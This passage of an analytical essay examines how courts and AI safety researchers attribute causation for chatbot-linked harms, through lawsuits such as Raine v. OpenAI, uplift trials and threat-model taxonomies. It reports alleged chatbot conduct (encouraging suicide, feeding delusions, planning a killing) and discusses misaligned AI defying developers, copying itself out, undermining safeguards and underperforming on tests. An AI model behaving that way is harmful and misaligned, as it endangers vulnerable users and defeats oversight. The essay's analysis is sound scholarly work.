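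A relative risk of 1.5 implies a 33% probability that the exposure caused the claimant's harm, a relative risk of 2 implies 50%, and a relative risk of 4 implies 75%. To show that the exposure more likely than not caused the harm, the claimant therefore needs a relative risk above 2. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1995), a federal appeals court applied this rule to the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, requiring evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

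The formula is flawed because it gives only the share of excess cases, and Greenland and Robins showed that this is a minimum for the share that the exposure helped to cause. In their example, radiation raises the number of leukaemia cases in a group of soldiers from 18 to 24, a relative risk of 1.33. The formula gives 25%, so every soldier with leukaemia would lose in court, even if the radiation had harmed them all.

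The rule also creates an abrupt cut-off. A company whose product raises a risk by 90% would owe nothing, while one whose product raises it by 110% might have to compensate every user who fell ill.

In the invented figures for heavy chatbot use, the relative risk was 4 for vulnerable people and 1.5 for everyone else. With those numbers, a vulnerable user could meet the standard but a previously healthy one could not, so the rule makes a trigger case harder to win than an amplifier case.

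The 1995 court accepted that a claimant could combine a relative risk below 2 with evidence about the individual. A chat log or the timing of an illness could be such evidence. Individual evidence may be important in chatbot cases because the Danish and Vanderbilt hospital studies didn't compare otherwise similar patients with and without chatbot use, so they can't be used to calculate a relative risk.

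### Legal doctrines for the four roles

Courts don't use the four causal roles, but each role has a rough legal counterpart.

| Role | Closest legal doctrine | What the defendant is likely to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Liability for an illness that the product brought about | Whether the person was really well before |
| Amplifier | Aggravation of an existing condition; taking the victim as found | How much of the harm would have happened anyway |
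| Co-creator | Joint contribution; "material contribution" under Section 230 | Whether the user or the model supplied the harmful part |
| Target of belief | None, unless the design or output encouraged the belief | Whether the product did anything at all |

A recent trigger claim concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that helped bring the suit in October 2026, describes him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, allege that ChatGPT caused both his mental illness and his suicide. Defendants in such cases have a strong reason to search the medical history, because evidence of earlier illness would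 turn the claim into one about aggravation.

One doctrine that fits the amplifier role is the eggshell-skull rule, under which a defendant takes the victim as found. A company can't escape liability by showing that a sturdier person would have suffered less. If a defective chatbot causes a relapse in someone with schizophrenia, it is no defence that most users would only have been tired the next day. The claimant still has to prove that the chatbot was defective.

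Under the aggravation rule, the patient can recover damages for the relapse, or for having it sooner, but not for the existing schizophrenia. This resembles Greenland and Robins's suggestion to treat each degree of severity as a separate outcome. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT deepened his existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Under the same rule, he doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused his bipolar disorder.

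Several causes can each be a substantial factor in one harm, so a defendant whose product was a co-creator can't avoid liability just because someone else also contributed. When a California jury divides fault between the parties, its percentages must add up to 100%, unlike causal shares in epidemiology. The jury is dividing responsibility for a loss, so a finding of "30% at fault" doesn't mean that removing the product would have prevented 30% of the harm.

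Several complaints describe co-creation. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a November 2026 suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him. Other suits concern non-psychiatric harms. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers one in which parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled their daughter's seizures. If that is true, the chatbot supplied an essential part of the harm, like the one that doubled a mother's tablets in the invented case.

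Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, also depends on who supplied the harmful part. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, but it doesn't protect the service for content it helped to create or develop. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a site loses this protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The case concerned Roommates.com, which made users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and used the answers to match them. The court found that the compulsory questions counted as a material contribution, but that providing a blank box for further comments did not.

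A chatbot writes its own replies, so they are hard to see as information from someone else. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text. A company could still argue that the user supplied the unlawful part and the model only reworded it. That argument would be more convincing if the model had corrected the spelling in a fraudulent bank letter than if it had added a 24-hour deadline. A record of who introduced each idea could therefore be as useful to judges as to researchers.

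If an AI system is only the target of a belief, it has not caused anything in the legal sense. A company isn't liable merely because someone who has never used its chatbot believes the chatbot is controlling their thoughts. It may be liable if the system's design or output encouraged the belief. Many complaints allege this, listing a chatbot's human-like mannerisms among its defects.

### Why plaintiffs plead design

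The lawyers in these cases write mostly about features such as memory, flattery and missing age checks, even though the transcripts are the most disturbing evidence. One reason is that US courts generally don't treat words, images or ideas as products. In James v. Meow Media (2002), which followed a school shooting in Kentucky, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the games, films and websites the killer had used were not products. Strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defect even if it was not careless, applies only to products.

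The First Amendment gives claimants another reason to avoid basing claims on content. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the developer Character Technologies argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. Section 230 also gives claimants a reason to avoid content. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that claimants increasingly focus on design features they believe Section 230 doesn't protect.

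Social media cases made this strategy possible. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* describes a case in which a court treated Snap as a manufacturer with a duty to design a reasonably safe product. The case concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and the claim that it encouraged reckless driving did not depend on what anyone had posted. In later litigation over teenagers' use of social media, a federal court examined the platforms' features one by one instead of deciding whether a whole platform was a product.

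A design claim also suits a large group of cases, because all the users had the same product even though their conversations differed. But a design claim still depends on content. In the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), a woman alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no." She can show that this design harmed her only by showing what the chatbot wrote.

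Focusing on design adds a step to the causal argument, because the claimant has to link a design choice to the chatbot's replies as well as the replies to the harm. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words. Without that knowledge, it is difficult to prove that an alternative design would have produced a safer reply. A claimant could run the same conversation through a different version of the model, as researchers did in DelusionEval, but would still have to guess how the user would have responded.

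### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. None of its allegations has been tested at trial.

The family alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and started confiding in it within a few months. They say it discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might find, and offered to draft a suicide note. They allege that in his last conversation it assessed the arrangements he had made.

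According to the complaint, these replies resulted from deliberate choices. It lists five features of GPT-4o that allegedly encouraged dependency: memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, pressure to continue conversations, and constant availability. It also describes two changes to OpenAI's rules on self-harm, which ChatGPT originally refused to discuss. In May 2024, OpenAI allegedly told ChatGPT to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead.

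OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT did not cause it. The main disagreements concern different legal questions.

| Family's allegations | OpenAI's response | What the dispute bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Adam was a hardworking student who was eager to plan his future | He told ChatGPT that he had had risk factors for several years before using it, including recurring suicidal thoughts | Factual cause and aggravation |
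| ChatGPT drew him away from his family | It directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times | Defect and factual cause |
| ChatGPT became his closest confidant | He told it that he had repeatedly asked people for help and that they had ignored him | Other causes |
| He used ChatGPT in the way that OpenAI had designed it to work | He broke its terms of use, according to the family lawyer's account of the filing | Misuse |

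Even if OpenAI is right about the risk factors, ChatGPT could still have made a difference. It would be an amplifier instead of a trigger, and the family could rely on the rule that a defendant takes the victim as found. The court would still have to decide whether Adam would have died in April 2025 if the chatbot had kept its earlier refusal rule. He might have found the same information on a website, but a website would not have replied to him through the night, so the family emphasises the relationship as well as the information.

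The referrals are relevant, but the total alone is hard to interpret. The family alleges that Adam was having more than 300 chats a day with ChatGPT by April. If so, about 100 referrals over seven months would be fewer than his chats in one day. Their timing matters too, since a referral followed by practical help is very different from one that ends the discussion.

The family's figures have a similar weakness. The family says that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language, and links this increase to the February rule change. But a worsening illness could also have caused it. OpenAI's records might help separate these explanations. The family's would look stronger if conversations about self-harm became longer among many similar users immediately after the change, and weaker if they did not.

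The misuse defence also depends on foreseeability. In California, misuse relieves a manufacturer of liability only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it. OpenAI would have difficulty showing that here, because it had written rules for conversations about suicide. Those rules would also make it harder to argue that the suicide itself was unforeseeable.

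No court had decided these questions by February 2026, when Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped the Raine case with 11 others over the Raines' objection (*Order Re*, 2026). He paused all 12 cases until another judge could take charge of them. One of the other plaintiffs is Allan Brooks, the Canadian businessman who asked the question about pi. Tech Justice Law expected the Habib case and two others to join the group in October.

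### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed early ruling concerns Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14 after using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed.

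The judge held that the app could be a product for claims based on its design. Garcia had complained that the app didn't verify users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent content. According to the passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects." This is a but-for claim, but the judge did not decide whether it was true. At that stage, a court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are correct and asks whether they would be enough to win. The judge also declined to hold, at that point, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

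Garcia's claim against Google shows that a chain of causes can extend back to a developer's supplier. She alleged that Character Technologies could not have built the app without Google's computing infrastructure. The same could be said of electricity, but the judge also considered that Google had allegedly tailored its services to this customer and that its own employees had warned about the risks of such models. The judge allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrong, which requires its assistance to have been a substantial factor. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court could not consider any evidence from Google about corrective measures taken after those warnings.

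The judge refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties then agreed to settle, as *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* notes, and announced the settlement in January 2026, so a jury will not decide whether the app caused Setzer's death. The settlement isn't evidence that the app did or didn't cause his death, since companies also settle to avoid costs and publicity.

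### Two deaths in one family

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court, in one of the 12 grouped cases. His estate sued separately in federal court.

Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, says that his mental health had begun to decline in 2018. The estate's complaint alleges that ChatGPT created and expanded a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe," and that the deaths would not have occurred but for his relationship with the chatbot. Both allegations can be true, because someone can be ready to believe something and still not act on it without further encouragement. If they are true, ChatGPT was both an amplifier and a co-creator.

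OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the mother's case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that a design that encouraged delusions and violence towards others, causing Adams's death, is not necessarily the same as one that encouraged self-harm, causing Soelberg's. The risks OpenAI knew about might also differ.

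The same conversations could therefore have been a cause of one death and not the other. Perhaps the chatbot persuaded Soelberg that his mother was an enemy, and he would not otherwise have attacked her, but his illness would have led him to suicide anyway. The reverse is also possible. A database with one causal label for the whole event could not record either result.

The two estates also face different arguments about superseding causes. OpenAI could argue that Soelberg's crime broke the causal link to the death of his mother, Adams, and that his deliberate act broke the link to his own death. Adams also never chose to take the risk of using the product. Seeborg's ruling was only about whether the federal case could continue, so it doesn't settle these questions.

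### Shootings and what the company knew

Foreseeability is especially important when a user attacks strangers. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit. The company argues that it could not have known about the plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

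OpenAI's claim that it "could not have known" may mean that no employee read these conversations, or that nothing in them would have revealed a plan to someone who did. The widow might answer the first argument by saying that the company should have had a better detection system, but the second would be much harder for her to overcome.

OpenAI can't argue as easily that it was unaware of the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Families have filed seven suits for negligence and for supplying a defective product (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Edelson PC (2026), they allege that OpenAI's systems flagged the killer's account eight months before the killings and that a safety team urged managers to notify the police. OpenAI closed the account and has acknowledged that it did not alert the police.

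This negligence claim doesn't depend on any of the four roles. Even if ChatGPT had contributed nothing to the plan, the families could argue that the company knew about the danger and should have reported it. They would still have to show that a report would probably have led the police to prevent the shooting. The product claim, by contrast, requires the chatbot itself to have contributed.

Courts can occasionally act before a harm gets worse. In the stalking case quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, the woman alleges that her ex-boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes her claim that he could not have produced them at such volume and speed without it, an allegation of uplift. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*,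 a judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep his account locked until the next hearing in May. The judge could do this without deciding how much of the past harassment the chatbot caused.

No jury is known to have decided by early December 2026 whether a chatbot caused a death.

### New rules on autonomy and proof

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. For example, a chatbot company can't defend itself by pointing out that no employee wrote or approved a particular reply.

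Under AB 316, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so companies aren't automatically liable for what their systems do. OpenAI's main argument in the Raine case, that ChatGPT did not cause the death, would remain available, as would an argument that no safer design was feasible.

The European Union has gone further by changing how claimants can prove causation. Directive 2024/2853 explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court must presume some of these in certain circumstances:

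- If the claimant proves that the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes what the claimant could not fully prove.
- If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective.

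The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a fault in a medication app doubles a user's dose, and the user overdoses. The overdose is typical of the defect, so the company would have to show that something else caused it. It is less clear that psychosis is typically consistent with excessive flattery, since most people who use a flattering chatbot don't become psychotic. A patient with psychosis would probably rely on the complexity rule, and the company would respond with the patient's medical history.

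The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination as such, so applicants whom the lettings agency's model rejected would need to use other laws. It doesn't cover purely financial losses either, so the retired teacher who lost her savings would also have trouble. The AI was an amplifier in both invented cases, but the type of harm still determines which laws the victims can use.

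### Responsibility for the past and prevention

A court has to decide whether a particular defendant should pay for the harm. It doesn't need to compare every step that could have prevented the harm and can't order improvements from people who haven't been sued. In Rothman and Greenland's example of the broken hip, a lawyer might look for whoever caused the head injury, although a handrail would be a cheaper way to prevent the next fall.

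Liability can make harmful designs expensive and so encourage companies to prevent harm, but it can also encourage them to do whatever looks best in court. For example, a chatbot that displays a crisis number after every sad message would produce an impressive referral count, but users might learn to ignore the referrals.

A company can also improve its product before anyone settles causation. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager may be in distress. To find out whether these controls prevent harm, researchers would need to study the families who use them, whatever a jury decides about Adam's death.

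## Causal roles in catastrophic threat models

AI companies have no record like Adam's chat log to examine when they try to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They start instead from a *threat model*, a description of who could cause the harm, by what means and with how much help from AI. Like people who classify past harms, they can then group threats by the type of harm or by the AI system's causal role. For example, a company could have separate teams for biological weapons and cyberattacks, or for malicious users and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

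### Sorting by who means harm

Google DeepMind's scheme follows the second pattern. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI at least as capable as 99% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It covers only harms serious enough to significantly damage humanity.

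| Area | What happens | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Training the model to refuse, monitoring users, vetting them, preventing theft of the model |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | Better oversight during training, limits on what the AI can reach, monitoring its actions |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | Testing, gradual release, keeping AI out of extremely high-stakes settings |
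| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | New norms and institutions |

Shah and colleagues grouped harms by abstract features, such as which actor has bad intent, rather than by domains such as cyber offence, so that similar measures could prevent the harms in each group. This reasoning mostly holds for misuse. Training a model to refuse harmful requests and vetting its users help whether a user wants to make a biological virus or malicious software. But the domain still matters, because developers need different tests to find out whether a model can help with each. Some defences are also specific to one domain. Rapid software patching, which Shah and colleagues also recommend, does not protect people from a biological virus.

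The reasoning doesn't hold for structural risks. Shah and colleagues say that these risks often need a bespoke approach, so they don't share a remedy. Their plan doesn't cover them.

Another reason to distinguish misuse from misalignment is that a remedy for one can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a terrorist. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

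Misalignment is harder to distinguish from mistakes, because the distinction depends on what the AI "knows." If an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance, that is a mistake. But Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, so that it includes a bias a model has learned as a kind of instinct. A chatbot that has learned to flatter people could therefore count as misaligned when it confirms a delusion.

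Shah and colleagues say that their scheme "is not a categorization", since its areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. Shah and colleagues would respond with defences against both misuse and misalignment, which would be harder to justify if each case could have only one label.

### Sorting by who is accountable

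Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, wanted a scheme that would cover every large-scale harm to society. They borrowed the idea of a fault tree, which safety engineers use to check that they haven't missed a way for a system to fail. To classify a harm, a reader works through these questions:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the AI? If not, the type is *diffusion of responsibility*.
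2. Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the harm was *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it was *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, the type is *willful indifference*.
5. Were they acting mainly for a state? If so, the type is *state weaponization*, and otherwise it is *criminal weaponization*.

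Critch and Russell's taxonomy has a category for every harm, but they think a taxonomy must also reveal new risks or suggest helpful interventions. Sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, for example, would cover every case but be useless.

Their questions are about an AI's creators, whereas Shah and colleagues look at its user and the AI itself. If a terrorist uses a commercial chatbot to plan an attack, Shah and colleagues classify it as misuse. The company meant no harm, so the tree classifies the attack by what the company expected, unless the terrorist counts as a creator for having repurposed the chatbot. A regulator deciding whom to hold responsible would care what the company expected, but an engineer would want the chatbot to refuse regardless.

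Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, sort risks into three classes. A risk is *AI-driven* if the system's own decisions contribute substantially to the harm, *AI-enabled* if AI increases what a harmful user can do, and *sociotechnical* if the harm comes from interactions among people, institutions and technology. They say that the classes overlap and aren't exhaustive. Every AI in use has a social setting, so the third class mostly draws attention to causes the other two might leave out.

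The table applies the three schemes to some possible harms.

| Harm | Shah and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist gets help from a commercial chatbot | Misuse | Depends on what the company expected | AI-enabled |
| An AI knowingly defies its developer and disables a power station | Misalignment | Depends on what the developer expected | AI-driven |
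| A grid agent unknowingly overloads a power line | Mistake | Probably worse than expected | AI-driven, sociotechnical or both |
| Many firms' trading programs interact and crash a market | Structural | Diffusion of responsibility | Sociotechnical |

None of these schemes measures how much the AI contributed. Two cases of a chatbot helping a terrorist could both be classified as misuse, even if one chatbot only repeated what is in any textbook and the other supplied a step the terrorist could not have worked out himself.

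### Measuring uplift

The size of that contribution is the AI's *uplift*. For a given harm, it can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(harm with the AI) − P(harm without the AI)

"Without the AI" means with the tools people already have, such as search engines and textbooks. The calculation uses the same subtraction that gave the extra risk from heavy chatbot use.

Researchers usually can't measure the probability of a catastrophe, so they measure whether AI helps people with tasks that an attacker would have to do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

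Some researchers divide the two values instead of subtracting them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes such a ratio as its main measure. Ratios are easy to understand but can mislead, as these invented figures show.

| Attempt | Chance of success without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice tries to make and release a dangerous virus | 1 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 in 100,000 |
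| A skilled gang tries to break into a hospital's network | 40 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 1.25 | 10 in 100 |

The ratio is eight times larger for the virus, but the difference is more than a thousand times larger for the break-in. With 100 attempts of each kind a year, AI would add 10 break-ins a year and about one outbreak every 111 years.

A company could still reasonably give the virus priority because of the expected deaths. If an outbreak killed 100,000 people and a break-in killed one on average, AI would add an expected 900 deaths a year from outbreaks and 10 from break-ins. The ratio of 10 doesn't justify that priority, since it would be the same if the virus only gave people a cold. The ratio is also infinite whenever the person had no chance of succeeding without AI, whether AI raises the chance to one in a million or to certainty.

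AI can also increase the number of people who attempt attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates the cost of AI-enabled cyberattacks, assumes that AI attracts less skilled people to the most difficult kinds of intrusion and that most of them fail. Suppose 100 experts attempt such an attack and 40 succeed. AI then attracts 100 newcomers, of whom 10 succeed. The average success rate falls from 40% to 25%, but the number of successful attacks rises from 40 to 50. A researcher who compared only success rates would wrongly conclude that AI had reduced the danger.

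### Which tools count as already available?

The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate of how much risk an AI system adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes as its baseline attackers who use little or no AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from tools in 2021, before ChatGPT. A company could instead compare its model with everything on the market today, including its competitors' models. The risk that a new model adds to that market is its *marginal risk*.

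Suppose five companies release equally dangerous models. If any one of them withdrew its model, attackers would use the other four, so each model's marginal risk is about zero. All five companies could use this argument to justify their releases, even though the models together created the whole danger. Courts face a similar problem when two fires merge and either alone would have burned down the house. If risk were measured against a 2021 baseline, none of the companies could use the others' models as an excuse.

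But a fixed baseline can't show how much harm a company would prevent by acting alone. If four dangerous models are already available, withholding a fifth may prevent very little. OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. It compares a model's biological and chemical help with the help 2021 tools gave, but says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would first have to confirm the release rigorously, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

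### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work similar to making a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on their own over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

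The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded. Uplift was −1.4 percentage points, but so few people succeeded that the result is very uncertain. The data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

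Results on the separate tasks suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures on average. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that models would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

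Novices gained much more, in relative terms, on biology problems they could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This gain of about 12 percentage points was slightly smaller than the 13.5 points for growing cells, but it more than tripled accuracy, while success at growing cells rose by only a quarter. The paper describes its result as "4.16×" more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in accuracy.

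One explanation for the weak laboratory results is that beginners lack *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people get only from experience. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that this was only part of the problem. In the DNA task, 56 people with language models appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. Their notebooks showed that many had used the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method. Only 29 had a workable plan, and up to 41% of them succeeded, compared with the 21% calculated from the original coding.

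In the chat transcripts, the models often gave bad advice, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think newer models could provide more uplift. This is plausible, but confirming it would require another trial, because better advice doesn't help when a beginner makes a physical mistake, such as spilling the sample.

Even a large effect in such a trial would be far from enough to show that AI makes a catastrophe likely. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to an existential catastrophe into steps, including the first harmful effects, their spread, the failure of attempts to stop them and the failure to recover. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the others. The volunteers also had no wish to hurt anyone, so the trial can't show how many people would try to cause harm.

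### How safety frameworks sort their risks

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework that lists the most dangerous capabilities and explains what the company will do if a model acquires them. They tend to group risks by subject, such as biological weapons, but the thresholds within each group often depend on what the AI contributes.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

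| Category | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats, compared with 2021 tools | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
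| AI self-improvement | Is as useful as a good mid-career engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

The biological "High" threshold explicitly concerns uplift. Several of the other thresholds concern autonomy, or how much the AI can do without a person, which is a different causal question. For example, an AI agent that carries out by itself an attack that criminals can already buy for $50 is highly autonomous but provides little uplift, while a chatbot can provide a lot of uplift just by giving an expert the one idea missing from a weapon design, with no autonomy.

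AI self-improvement isn't really a content category, since it describes a capability that could lead to many kinds of harm. The framework also lists capabilities that need more research, including undermining safeguards and underperforming on tests, which are model behaviors.

The framework's safeguards also depend on the causal route. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for misaligned models. A model with "High" biological capability needs safeguards against misuse before release. One with "High" cyber capability needs those and also safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. A safety team therefore can't choose safeguards from the label "cybersecurity" alone.

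In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company gave Astra's autonomy as the reason, saying that with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step." This is a serious capability, but the rating isn't an estimate of how many more attacks would succeed. The thresholds may also change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

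Causal wording can still be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that sets its biological and cyber thresholds at "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools. The framework recommends controlled trials to measure uplift but doesn't define "material." If a trial found that a model made success 1.4 times as likely, the company could decide that the model had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't.

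The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a further test of the pattern. A statement by the chairs who led the drafting, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", which are the most advanced ones. CSET lists four risks that these providers must always assess:

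- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The weapons and cyber entries are content categories. Loss of control is a causal category because it describes how people come to be in danger rather than what happens to them. A cyberattack by an AI that had escaped human control would belong under two entries. Manipulation describes a method, which could lead to different harms, such as a lost election or lost savings.

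Companies and regulators tend to use content categories for dangers they already know, such as weapons, and causal categories for the danger that an AI might act on its own.

### Do the four roles carry over?

The psychiatric roles fit misuse better than they fit other catastrophic risks. If hackers already attack hospitals and AI lets them attack twice as many, the AI is an amplifier. If the AI also suggests targets and rewrites the plan over several weeks, it is a co-creator.

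The trigger role is harder to assign, because an attacker needs both the wish to do harm and the ability. Suppose a man has wanted to poison a reservoir for years but knows no chemistry until a chatbot teaches him, and a chemist has the skill but no such wish until a chatbot convinces her that her city deserves to die. Neither has ever hurt anyone, and in each case the chatbot supplies the one necessary cause that was missing. The chatbot is clearly a trigger for the chemist. For the man, it is an amplifier if his intention counts as an existing danger, and a trigger if only past violence counts.

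A coder could avoid this problem by recording intention and ability separately, as two parts of the person's prior state. The distinction matters because uplift trials measure only ability. A trial that found no uplift in laboratory skills would provide no evidence about whether chatbots can persuade a chemist to kill.

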